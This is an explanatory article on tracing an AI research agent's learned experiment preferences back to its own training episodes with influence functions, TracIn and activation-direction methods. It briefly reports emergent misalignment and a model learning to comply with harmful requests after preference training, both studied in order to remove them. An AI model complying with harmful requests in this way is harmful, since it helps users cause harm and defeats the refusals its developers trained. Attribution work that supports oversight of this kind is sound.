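# Tracing an AI agent's research preferences to its own experiments with training data attribution

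## What it means to trace a research preference to past experiments

Training data attribution is a family of methods for estimating how much each piece of training data contributed to a given behaviour of a machine-learning model. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on models that learn from a fixed collection of examples, such as labelled images or human-written text. Here, the training data are records of experiments that an AI agent ran itself. A research agent is a language model connected to tools that let it write code, start experiments and read the results. If its developers then train it on those results, it may come to choose some kinds of project or method more often than others. A research preference is a measurable tendency of this kind, whether or not the agent has feelings or wishes. Tracing the preference means finding out which past experiments produced it.

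Current agents differ in their research habits. *RSIGym* (2026), an environment in which agents try to improve AI models, compares agents built on Claude, DeepSeek and GPT models. The GPT agents started training a model after a median of 11 minutes, compared with 29 minutes for the others. This comparison shows that the habits exist, but not whether they come from human text, human feedback or the agents' own practice runs, which is harder to establish.

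### How an agent learns from its own experiments

A language model computes its output from its weights, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training changes the weights, and a copy saved at some point is called a checkpoint. The training program computes a loss, a number that is higher the worse the model does on some training items, and the gradient of that loss. The gradient has one entry per weight, which measures how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The program moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next items.

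When the items are human text, the loss measures how little probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. In reinforcement learning there is no text to imitate. Developers treat the model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation, and run a loop:

1. The agent reads a task and proposes an experiment, drawn at random according to the policy's probabilities.
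2. The agent, or a separate program, writes the code and runs the experiment.
3. A grader turns the result into a number, the reward.
4. The training program changes the weights so that choices with good grades become more probable, and the changed agent starts again at the first step.

Papers on reinforcement learning use "rollout" or "trajectory" for one sampled run of the policy. Here, "episode" means one complete experiment, from choosing what to try to the graded result, as recorded and used in training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book-length introduction to the field, says that reinforcement learning "finds its own data". After many rounds, the agent has produced most of its own training data.

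The fourth step needs a standard of comparison, because a grade of 0.6 may be excellent on one task and poor on another. That is the job of the advantage, which is how much better an episode turned out than expected. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, set out a common recipe, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). The agent makes n attempts at the same task, and the advantage A of each attempt is its grade minus the average grade of the group. The policy-gradient update is then

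new weights = old weights + γ × (1/n) × Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(episode i)

where γ is the step size, π(episode i) is the probability that the policy gave to what the agent did in episode i, and ∇ log π is the direction in which to move the weights to make those actions more probable. A positive advantage moves the weights that way. A negative one moves them the opposite way, so the agent becomes less likely to do the same again.

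### Agents trained on their own runs

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, ran this loop on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight language model. In one of their two settings, the model read the code for training a small language model and proposed, in words, a way to improve it. Separate software implemented each proposal and ran it on eight GPUs with a 25-minute limit. The reward was the reciprocal of the resulting loss, or zero if the run failed. Each round had 128 proposals. Training updated only the proposing model, not the software that wrote and ran the code.

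Before training, 51 of the 128 proposals in a round (40%) were one of two simple ideas: swapping one kind of normalisation layer for another, or averaging the weights of successive checkpoints. By round 68, the count was 119 (93%). The average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246, while the best reward in each round showed no clear upward trend. This is a measurable research preference in a model trained on the results of its own ideas. The model's own episodes can explain only the growth from 40% to 93%, because the initial 40% came from whatever training preceded them.

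An earlier case has a different cause. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, separately on each of 12 data-science competition tasks. Here the trained model produced the plan and the code together, and the competition's grader gave the reward, with partial credit for programs that got part of the way. Under standard training on a text-classification task, the model ended up proposing logistic regression, a simple statistical method that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, although slower solutions scored better.

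Part of the explanation is that faster approaches produce more training episodes. In a training period of length T, an approach that the policy chooses with probability π and takes time Δt to run yields about πT/Δt episodes. Halving the running time therefore doubles the number of episodes the approach contributes to the gradient, regardless of its merit. When Yang, He-Yueya and Liang weighted each update by the duration of the run, the model found slower and better methods, though its average running time still tended to fall.

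Real experiments are expensive, so newer systems run fewer of them. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, estimate that executing all 25,600 proposals in a training run would take about 1,152,000 GPU-hours and cost over $16 million. They instead trained Qwen3.8-27B to propose improvements to language models using grades predicted by a second language model, and from time to time ran a selection of highly rated proposals to keep the predictions accurate. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues likewise executed only about a tenth of their groups of attempts. In agents like these, the episode behind a preference may contain a predicted result instead of a real experiment.

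### The question as a counterfactual

The running example is an invented agent that chooses, on each task, between a small controlled ablation, which changes one component of a system and holds the rest fixed, and a large-scale run. Its probability p of choosing the ablation was 0.5 before training and 0.8 after several hundred rounds. Tracing this preference means finding which episodes account for the rise.

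One update can be worked out by hand for an agent with a single weight w, which chooses an ablation with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ) and a large run otherwise. The weight starts at w = 0, so p = 0.5. The gradient of the log-probability is then +0.5 for choosing an ablation and −0.5 for choosing a large run. The agent runs four episodes with an average grade of 0.55, and the step size is 1.

| Episode | Grade | Advantage | Push on w | p after an update without this episode |
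|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ablation | 0.8 | +0.25 | +0.125 | 0.511 |
| B: ablation | 0.6 | +0.05 | +0.025 | 0.522 |
| C: large run | 0.7 | +0.15 | −0.075 | 0.533 |
| D: large run, crashed | 0.1 | −0.45 | +0.225 | 0.500 |

The four pushes average 0.075, which takes p from 0.500 to 0.519. The strongest push towards ablations came from D, a large run that crashed. The crash lowered the probability of choosing a large run, which raised the probability of choosing an ablation because there were only two options. Someone who tried to explain the agent's preference for ablations by searching the log for successful ones would have missed D.

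The last column repeats the update with the three remaining episodes, measuring their advantages against their own average. The change it reveals is the leave-one-out effect. *CUPID* (2025), a work on choosing training data for robots, gives the general form, which in the terms used here is

leave-one-out effect of z = f(model trained without z) − f(model trained on all the data)

where z is a training item and f is the target function, the number computed from the model whose change one wants to explain. Here f is simply p. For D the effect is 0.500 − 0.519 = −0.019, and the minus sign means that D had been raising p. Without D there would have been no preference after this update. Episode B is odder. It pushed w up, yet p ends higher without it, because its weak push had diluted the average. So even in a model with one weight, an episode's push and the effect of removing that episode are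 different quantities.

The counterfactual question is whether the agent would hold this preference if its developers had left this episode out of its training. With thousands of episodes, the answer for any one of them will usually be "yes, and almost as strongly", so it often makes more sense to ask about a group, such as all the large runs that crashed. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, did this with a behaviour he planted by giving a small language model extra reward for answering a nonsense prompt with a particular nonsense word. Retraining without the specially rewarded rollouts lowered the rate of the behaviour by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 in three runs, while leaving out a random set of the same size did not change it.

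The counterfactual needs a more precise definition before anyone computes it. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) points out that training involves chance, so the same data can yield different models and the proper comparison is between two distributions of possible training runs. For an agent that gathers its own data, leaving out an experiment can mean either keeping the agent's later experiments fixed or allowing them to change as well. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) centres its analysis on this complication. The definition must also specify the unit of data. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines the effect for a single use of a record in a single update, which is much finer than a whole experiment.

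Measuring leave-one-out effects directly also takes a great deal of compute. *LoRIF* (2026) reports doing so for just 50 text sequences; averaging over 50 random seeds took 2,550 training runs, each on about a thousand sequences. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that retraining once per training item is infeasible at the scale of large language models. The problem is worse for research agents. The 68 rounds of Si and colleagues come to roughly 8,700 episodes, and by simple multiplication, repeating the training once with fresh experiments could take up to 29,000 GPU-hours. Attribution methods therefore estimate the effect instead of measuring it. Work on attribution for agents that collect their own data is recent; *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) describes itself as the first such study.

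### Why an overseer would ask

An overseer, who must decide how far to rely on an agent's choices, would want to know whether a preference rests on evidence. Some learned preferences can be checked against published work. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model to predict which of two papers drew more citations, using about 720,000 pairs of papers matched by field and date, and then used its predictions to train a second model to propose research ideas. Although a citation count is not an argument, the papers in each pair are public and state their reasons, so a sceptic can read them and what other scientists wrote in reply.

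A preference that an agent acquired from private experiments may be backed only by a log of proposals and grades, perhaps thousands of entries long, that possibly no person has read. If asked why it prefers ablations, the agent would generate its answer from the same weights, and nothing guarantees that the answer matches what happened in training. This problem would grow if the field shifted away from human-generated data towards systems that learn by acting and getting feedback, as Richard Sutton and David Silver advocate, according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*.

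The two agents described above show why a preference's origin matters. Si and colleagues found that proposals with long reasoning failed to execute more often than those with short reasoning. They suspect that the model moved to simple ideas because complicated ones tended to break in implementation. If so, the preference for two simple ideas partly reflects the limits of a coding tool. The preference for logistic regression reflects how quickly it runs. A scientist wouldn't accept either as a reason to think the favoured method is better, and the final preference looks the same whichever history produced it. Similarly, the invented agent's experiment D may have crashed because large runs of that type are unsound or because a disk was full. An overseer who knows that D matters can open the record and check.

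The history behind a preference sometimes supports it. On autoregressive language models (the kind that generate text word by word), proposals from the model that Lin and colleagues trained brought an average improvement of 17.06 thousandths of a bit per byte in real runs on held-out tasks, compared with 6.51 for GPT-6-sol, a frontier model. At least some of what the trained model learned to favour therefore works, and tracing such a preference could recover evidence that human researchers do not yet have.

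### Weights and notes

Many research agents also learn without changing their weights, by writing things down and rereading them later. The agent in *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a growing library of lessons from its experiments. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tests five frontier agents that carry stored material from one task to the next, and finds that on average this helps them reach stronger solutions sooner.

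An agent that avoids large runs because its notes file lists three crashes also has a research preference, but tracing it hardly requires training data attribution. The overseer can read the file, delete the entry and run the agent again. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) uses nearly the same design, in which a model extracts lessons from a finished task, then attempts a new task once with them and once without. Nobody can delete an episode from the weights this way, because each training update slightly changes a great many weights and every later update starts from the result.

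An agent can learn in both ways at once. The model that Lin and colleagues trained also read the results of earlier experiments before making a proposal, so a change in its proposals could come from its training or from what was in its prompt. Isolating the effect of training requires comparing the proposals from checkpoints before and after training when both are given identical prompts, including the same notes.

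## Measuring the preference to be explained

An attribution method needs a target function f, such as the probability p in the earlier example of a single update, and cannot work on a sentence like "the agent prefers ablations". *MAGIC* (2025), a method for predicting the effect of training data, defines f as any function that takes a model and returns a single number. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that users have to choose the function themselves.

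Two reasonable measures of a preference can rank training episodes differently. Suppose that episode X mostly taught the agent a terse technical style. It raised the log-probability of a test proposal for an ablation by 0.30, and that of a rival proposal for a large run, written in the same style, by 0.28. Episode Y raised the log-probability of the ablation proposal by 0.10 and lowered that of the large-run proposal by 0.15. If the target is the log-probability of the ablation proposal, X ranks first. If the target is the difference between the two log-probabilities, Y ranks first, with a score of 0.25 against 0.02 for X. Only the second ranking shows which episode did more to make the agent favor the ablation over the large run.

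Attribution results also depend on the choice of target in real models. *Under the Influence* reports training small language models with and without the sentences that contain a given grammatical feature, then checking whether influence scores pick out those sentences. For two of the four features, using a correct test sentence alone as the target worked about as well as using the contrast between a correct and an incorrect one. For the other two (reflexive pronouns such as "himself", and words such as "anymore" that need a negation), the correct sentence alone was not enough.

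Work on image generators shows that the best target for attribution is not always the quantity to be explained. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023) found that the gradient of the training loss can be a poor choice even for explaining that same loss. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) found that using the training loss as a stand-in target predicted changes in a measure of image probability better than using the measure itself. So even when a target measures a preference well, the list of influential training data it yields needs to be checked by retraining before anyone trusts it.

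### A target built from matched pairs

A research preference is a comparison, so its target should be one too. Evaluators can write n tasks and, for each task i, two proposals: Aᵢ, a small ablation, and Bᵢ, a large-scale run. Both proposals address the same question with the same dataset. The prompt gives the task and both proposals, and asks the agent to write out the one it would run. The margin of a pair is

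mᵢ = log π(Aᵢ | prompt) − log π(Bᵢ | prompt)

where π(Aᵢ | prompt) is the probability that the policy gives to answering with Aᵢ. The target f is the average margin over all pairs, with each pair presented in both orders.

The proposals are shown in both orders because a model may favour whichever comes first. If the margin in favour of the ablation is 1.9 when it comes first and 1.1 when it comes second, the average of 1.5 measures the preference, and the 0.4 difference between each margin and that average is the effect of position.

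The comparison also needs to control for length. A text's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), none of which is above zero, so longer proposals tend to score lower. The simplest solution is to write pairs of equal length. Dividing each sum by the number of tokens also works, but the result no longer converts into a chance of choosing A.

If A and B are equally long and are the only answers the agent gives, the margin m is the log-odds of choosing A. The probability of choosing A is then p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), the same formula as in the single-update example.

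A second invented agent already leaned towards ablations before it ran any experiments. Its margin is 0.4 before training on its own episodes and 1.5 afterwards, so its chance of choosing the ablation rises from about 60% to 82%. Because the margin rises by 1.1 and e¹·¹ is about 3, the odds triple, from about 1.5:1 to about 4.5:1.

These percentages describe a typical pair and can mislead if the pairs differ a lot. For example, margins of 3 and 0 also average 1.5, but the agent would choose the ablation 95% of the time in the first pair and 50% in the second, or 73% on average. The spread is therefore worth checking before attributing the mean.

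Counting how often the agent picks the ablation would not give a useful gradient. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, when they asked which training sentences teach a model to prefer a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves every right-or-wrong verdict unchanged and occasionally flips one, so the gradient of accuracy is either zero or undefined. A margin changes smoothly with the weights, so it can be used as the target instead.

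Log-odds also avoid a distortion in the probability scale. For the agent with a single weight w in the worked example, the log-odds of an ablation are simply w. Raising w by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the log-odds wherever the agent starts, but it adds 2.4 percentage points to a probability of 60% and only 1.4 points to one of 82%. If probability were the target, later episodes would appear to have less effect just because the preference was already strong. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) also uses a log-odds target for most of its classification experiments.

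Dai and colleagues' target passes each margin through a curve that gives less weight to pairs on which the model already has a clear preference, rather than taking the plain mean. By their formula, a pair with a margin of 0.4 has a weight of 0.40, and a pair with a margin of 1.5 has a weight of 0.18. That suits the study of weak grammatical preferences, but someone explaining a strong research preference would probably not want to discount the pairs that show it most clearly.

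Their check is worth copying, though. They used up to 500 pairs per grammatical phenomenon to find influential sentences and kept the remaining pairs for evaluation. After setting aside the sentences that contained the phenomenon, they removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained. For all 15 phenomena in all five models, this reduced accuracy on the held-out pairs more than removing a matched random group did, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points. This is evidence that margins can work as targets, but the models had only about 67 million weights and learned from Wikipedia, so it doesn't show that margins work for agents.

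The choice of pairs also determines which preference f measures. If the ablation needs less compute than the alternative in every pair, f cannot distinguish a preference for ablations from a preference for experiments that need little compute. Some pairs should therefore include an ablation that needs more compute than the large run it is paired with.

### Comparing checkpoints

An attribution method that scores the agent's episodes will rank them even if the preference is older than all of them. Measuring f on saved checkpoints guards against this, and it costs far less than attribution. For the second invented agent the results might be:

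| Checkpoint | f | Chance of choosing the ablation |
|---|---|---|
| After training on human text | 0.1 | 52% |
| After training on human feedback, before any experiments | 0.4 | 60% |
| After 100 rounds of experiments | 0.5 | 62% |
| After 200 rounds | 1.3 | 79% |
| After 300 rounds | 1.5 | 82% |

The agent's own experiments can explain at most the rise of 1.1 since the second row. Of that rise, 0.8 came between rounds 100 and 200, so the search should start there. If f had already been 1.4 before the first experiment, the episodes could explain almost none of the preference, and the cause would lie in human text or human feedback. The evaluators should use the same prompts for all checkpoints and repeat the measurement on fresh pairs, since results from 20 pairs may shift by chance.

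Knowing when a preference changed does not fully identify the cause. An episode from round 50 may have altered the agent in a way that mattered only once later episodes built on it. Some preferences also develop gradually. In the OLMo 2 case described below, a harmful behaviour grew gradually during one stage of training, at least on the ten prompts the researchers used to track it. By comparing the model before and after that stage, they learned which dataset to search, but not where in it to look.

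### The pull of shared words

Many attribution studies use a single test text as their target, and the items they retrieve often share words with it. This happens because making a proposal about dropout on the CIFAR-10 image dataset more probable, for example, means changing the weights that help produce the words "dropout" and "CIFAR-10". Training on other texts with those words changed many of the same weights, so the gradients of those texts tend to point in a similar direction, which raises their influence scores.

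The effect is easiest to see in the word-embedding weights, where each word in the vocabulary has its own set of numbers. *TracIn-WE*, a score from *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022), uses only these weights. The paper addresses the objection that such a score may capture no influence between texts that share no words. It argues that language models often add start and end markers to every text, and that the gradients for these markers carry some of the meaning.

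Attribution may mislead an overseer by ranking episodes that match the test prompt's topic above the episodes that produced the preference. For example, if the overseer asks why the agent prefers an ablation on CIFAR-10, every episode that mentions CIFAR-10 may appear at the top of the list, while the crashed large runs that produced the preference used other datasets and rank far lower.

*Under the Influence* examined the ten highest-scoring sentences for factual questions, such as which country Paris is the capital of, in models trained on Wikipedia. Of these sentences, 66% mentioned only one of the two names involved and 19% mentioned both. Also, 22% of them were fragments without a verb, like a newspaper dateline. The study attributes this to a normalisation step that gives a single mention more weight in a short text. Short entries in an agent's log, such as the record of a run that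 crashed in its first minute, could rise in the ranking for the same reason.

An attribution may be correct even when the training text and the test share words, since sentences that mention only Paris may help a model learn facts about Paris. The matched-pair target at least reduces the effect of words that carry no information about the preference. Both proposals in a pair mention CIFAR-10, so its effect largely cancels in the subtraction, and averaging over many topics dilutes what remains. In the grammar study by Dai and colleagues, the influential sentences were only 1.15 to 1.33 times as similar in wording to the test pairs as random sentences were. Removing them also did more damage than removing sentences chosen by BM25, a search-engine formula that matches words without using the model. Words that always appear on the same side of a pair, such as "ablation", do not cancel, so evaluators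 should also vary how they describe each type of experiment.

### Concept Influence

Another remedy is to stop using the model's output as the target. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Some traits correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these numbers, so that the activations lie further along the direction when the text shows more of the trait. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, use such a direction v as the thing to explain. Their target is

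f(x) = v · a(x)

where a(x) is the list of activations at one layer for a test text x, and the dot product measures how far they lie along v. The remainder of the influence calculation stays the same. The test text still affects the result, because the gradient of f depends on x, but the target no longer rewards the exact words of an answer.

They tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They then ranked the examples, retrained without those at the top or bottom of the ranking, and had another language model rate the result from 0 to 100 for "evil" or sycophancy.

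The baselines were ordinary influence functions and two shortcuts that need no gradients. One shortcut, the vector filter, is the dot product of v with a training example's activations. The other, projection difference, first subtracts the activations for the answer the model would have given anyway. According to the results section, Concept Influence separated harmful from harmless examples better than influence functions in every dataset and for both traits, but the abstract describes the performance only as "comparable".

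In one example, the test answer gave violent advice about revenge and mentioned identity checks and speech laws in passing. Influence functions favoured groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence favoured groups about conspiracy theories, criminality and historical oppression.

Scoring 1,000 examples with the method took 1,170 seconds, about the same as the 1,161 seconds for influence functions. The vector filter took 57 seconds and projection difference took 142. These two faster methods did well when the training data resembled the test questions, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematics data, where the link between wrong sums and an "evil" character is indirect. This matters for research agents because the link between a crashed run and a later preference for ablations is also indirect.

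On OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations, the order changed. Training Qwen2-7B on all the English data raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. The vector filter, which takes little compute, gave the best result, reaching 67 with an "evil" score of 0.8 using only the safest 5% of the data. So neither the direction-based target nor the gradient calculation is best in every case. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven models in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. They found that rankings based on gradients, activations, embeddings and shared words agreed only weakly with one another, so an overseer who runs two kinds of method should expect them to rank the data differently.

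### Tracing a behaviour in OLMo 2

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) starts from a behaviour that nobody had planted in OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers published its training data and intermediate checkpoints. After training to imitate example answers, the model refused harmful requests. It was then trained on 378,341 pairs of answers, each with one accepted and one rejected. After this second stage, it sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

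The method compares two kinds of difference, both computed with the earlier checkpoint:

1. The researchers found 150 prompts on which the later model complied and the earlier one refused. For each, they subtracted the average activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer. The mean of these 150 differences is the probe.
2. For every training pair, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the accepted one. This difference represents what the pair taught.
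3. They ranked the pairs by how closely their differences pointed in the same direction as the probe.

Many of the top-ranked pairs contained a harmful request where the accepted answer complied and the rejected one refused, so the labels looked wrong. Xiao and Aranguri then removed the top pairs, or swapped their labels, and repeated the training stage. They measured how often the model responded harmfully to 120 real user prompts, with 100 answers per prompt. With the original data, 7.63% of answers were harmful.

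| Ranking method | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Swap 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | 4.96% |
| Gradient-based | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | 2.51% |
| Toxicity rated by a language model | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | 3.73% |
| Probe | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | 1.66% |

Removing the probe's top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, cut the behaviour by 63%, and swapping their labels cut it by 78%. Both reductions were larger than those from the alternatives at that size. But the probe was the weakest of the three targeted methods when only 3,000 pairs were removed, and the gradient-based method lowered the rate to 3.10% with 12,000 pairs, which is within the margin of error of the probe's best result for removal. Swapping the labels of 30,000 random pairs also lowered the rate by about a third, so not all of the 78% reflects good targeting. The probe's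 clearest advantage was its cost of about $30 in computing to rank the whole dataset, compared with $320 for the gradient-based method and $500 for the language model's ratings.

The study covers one harmful behaviour in one family of models, and its method relies on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. Xiao and Aranguri leave open whether the method extends to reinforcement learning. A research agent's episodes do not come in such pairs, though one could pair a well-graded and a badly graded attempt at the same task.

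### Naming the concept and testing the direction

Both remedies require someone to name the behaviour first. Kowal and colleagues had directions for "evil" and sycophancy, and Xiao and Aranguri had prompts that triggered the harmful answers. If an overseer builds a direction for "prefers ablations" but the agent has learned to avoid anything that takes over an hour, the method will rank episodes by the wrong concept.

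Xiao and Aranguri also tried to find behaviours without naming them first, by grouping random test prompts and training pairs whose differences pointed the same way. The groups included heavier use of bold type, longer replies to greetings and compliance with harmful requests, but a person had to examine each group to work out what it was. The paper credits this approach with discovering the behaviour. Goodfire, where Aranguri works, published a more careful web version, *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. It says the researchers first noticed the behaviour in a public collection of user prompts, and does not claim that grouping alone would have found it.

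The other assumption is that the direction drives the behaviour. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that model activations also encode wording, so a direction that separates ablation proposals from large-run proposals might only track their vocabulary. Xiao and Aranguri tested whether their probe drove behaviour by adding it to the earlier checkpoint's activations while it generated answers. Compliance rose from 0% to 29% on harmful requests with a formatting instruction and barely changed on those without one. The equivalent test for a research agent would add the direction to the activations of the checkpoint from before its experiments and measure whether f rises. If f does not change, the direction only correlates with the behaviour, and the ranking deserves little trust.

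A successful test shows only that the direction can produce the choice, not that the top-ranked episodes created the direction. The retraining results are therefore stronger evidence than the similarity scores. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) likewise describes its own similarity search as a proxy for influence, not a causal account.

### Whether the preference is correct

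Even a perfect attribution would not show whether the agent is right to prefer ablations. In the OLMo 2 study, the researchers had already judged the behaviour harmful, so a lower rate after removal was an improvement, and in the grammar study one sentence in each pair was correct, so a lower score was worse. If removing some episodes lowers f from 1.5 to 0.6, those episodes supported the preference, but we can't judge whether the drop is good or bad without knowing which type of experiment works better.

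To test whether the preference is right, evaluators need a separate measurement. They can run both proposals on a sample of new tasks and compare what they learn from each for the same amount of computing. The result may differ from what the preference's history suggests. A preference for ablations that began because a disk was full may still be right if ablations happen to suit the new tasks better. The preference may also be wrong even if it came from sound experiments, because those experiments used small models and the agent now works on larger ones.

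Attribution work in reinforcement learning also targets the probability of a single action or the agent's expected total reward. Expected reward is closer to a judgement of quality, because attributing it identifies the episodes that made the agent score better. But it reflects every fault of the grader. If the grader rewards quick results, the episodes that made the agent's research worse can also increase its reward.

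## How influence scores are calculated

Attribution methods use gradients to estimate how much each training item changed a target function f, such as the average margin over matched pairs. The methods differ mainly in how much of the training run they account for. The influence function uses only the finished model, while TracIn adds up an item's estimated effects on f over the steps that used it. Path-following methods also estimate how later training changed each step's effect.

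### The influence function

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s and 1980s to find the observations that most affected a fitted model, and used them mostly on small datasets. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them to modern machine learning. Their method calculates how the trained weights would change if a training item counted slightly more, then uses the result to estimate the effect of removing that item.

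Let L(z, θ) be the loss on item z for a model with weights θ. Training on n items finds the weights θ̂ that minimise the average loss, R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ). The derivation then runs as follows:

1. Add a small extra amount ε of item z's loss. The new weights θ(ε) minimise R(θ) + εL(z, θ).
2. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇R(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.
3. Differentiate this equation with respect to ε and set ε to zero. This gives H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, where H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that measures how sharply the average loss curves in each direction.
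4. Solve for the response of the weights: dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).
5. Item z makes up 1/n of the average loss, so removing it means setting ε to −1/n. The weights then change by about (1/n) H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

A small change in the weights changes f by the gradient of f times that change, so

removal effect of z ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ̂) · H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

The factor 1/n reflects the small effect of any one item among many. The item's gradient, ∇L(z, θ̂), shows how strongly and in which direction the item would still move the trained model's parameters. This gradient is small for items the model fits well and large for outliers, which can dominate the scores. The target's gradient, ∇f, isolates the part of the parameter change that affects the behaviour in question.

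The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, measures what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training items to the removal of one. If many items constrain the same weights, the loss curves sharply there and removing one item barely moves the weights. Removing an item that is nearly the only evidence on some question moves them further. Leaving this factor out can reverse the sign of a score. When Koh and Liang left it out for a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test image of a 7. With the factor included, many of those images turned out to be harmful.

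The formula can be checked by hand on an average of ten outcomes. Suppose ten experiments have a mean grade of 0.6, and a model with a single weight θ predicts the next grade. With the loss ½(θ − z)², the best θ is the mean, 0.6. The Hessian is 1, and if f is θ, the gradient of f is also 1. For an outcome of 1.0, the loss gradient is 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4, so the formula predicts that removing that outcome changes the mean by (1/10) × 1 × 1 × (−0.4) = −0.040. The other nine outcomes sum to 5.0 and average 0.556, so the actual change is −0.044.

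The estimate of −0.040 is too small in magnitude because the formula removes the outcome's gradient but still includes its contribution to the curvature of the loss. Nine outcomes contribute only nine-tenths as much curvature as ten, so the correct value is −0.040 divided by 0.9, or about −0.044. With 10,000 outcomes, the same error would be one part in 10,000.

Koh and Liang also used influence scores to trace a model's errors to its training data. They trained a model to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital, after removing most of the children from the training data so that three of the four remaining children had returned. The model then misjudged many children in the test set. Its weights didn't make the cause obvious, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one for being a child. But when they scored the training data for one misjudged child, the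 four children in it were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient.

The derivation assumes that training has reached a unique minimum, which rarely happens with large neural networks. The Hessian also has a row and a column for every weight, so for a language model it has to be approximated, with a method such as EK-FAC. The derivation further assumes that training minimises the average loss over a fixed set of examples, but each of a research agent's episodes contributes at one point in training, with an advantage calculated at that point.

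### TracIn

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from the individual training step. If step t uses only item z, it changes the weights by −ηₜ∇L(z, θₜ), where ηₜ is the learning rate, or step size. For a small step, the change in f is approximately the gradient of f times the change in the weights:

change in f at step t ≈ −ηₜ ∇f(θₜ) · ∇L(z, θₜ)

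The TracIn score of z is the sum of these changes over all the steps that used z. If a step uses a batch of b items, each receives 1/b of its own term. A positive score means that the item raised f, so it corresponds to a negative removal effect. (Garima and colleagues explain the loss on a test example and count reductions as positive, so their formula has no minus sign.)

The calculation doesn't need a Hessian or assume that training reached a minimum. Evaluators can also check the scores by adding them up, because the exact changes in f over all steps must sum to the total change, and the scores should do so approximately. For the second invented agent, whose margin rose by 1.1 during its own experiments, the scores of all its episodes should add up to about 1.1. If they added up to 0.3, the evaluators would know that the approximation had missed most of the change. On a small network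 for recognising digits, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the estimated and actual changes in test loss at each step.

Few developers save the weights after every step, so the practical version of TracIn uses saved checkpoints and scores each item as if training had used it once at each checkpoint. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, notes that this may reduce accuracy. The results also depend on which checkpoints are used. In an image-classification test with deliberately wrong labels, scores from one checkpoint identified more of the mislabelled deer and frogs, while scores from a later one identified more of the mislabelled trucks. Garima and colleagues recommend taking more checkpoints where the loss is falling fastest. For the second invented agent, the equivalent would be to take more between rounds 100 and 200, when most of its preference developed.

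The formula also assumes plain gradient descent. Developers often use Adam instead, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient according to its recent history, and the score should then use the rescaled step. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey of the field, calls the idealised version of the formula, with one item per step, unrealistic.

### How failures can build a preference

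For a policy-gradient update, the loss on an episode is −A log π(episode), where A is the advantage. The TracIn score for one step is therefore

score = η A ∇f · ∇log π(episode)

In the single-weight agent from the first worked example, w is the log-odds of choosing an ablation, and p is the corresponding probability. Let a be 1 if the agent chose an ablation and 0 if it chose a large run. The gradient of log π is then a − p. With w itself as the target, the score is exactly the amount by which the episode moves w:

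change in w = η A (a − p)

With a learning rate of 0.1 and advantages of +1 and −1, the possible scores are:

| Episode | Advantage | Score at p = 0.5 | Score at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation succeeds | +1 | +0.05 | +0.01 |
| Ablation fails | −1 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Large run succeeds | +1 | −0.05 | −0.09 |
| Large run fails | −1 | +0.05 | +0.09 |

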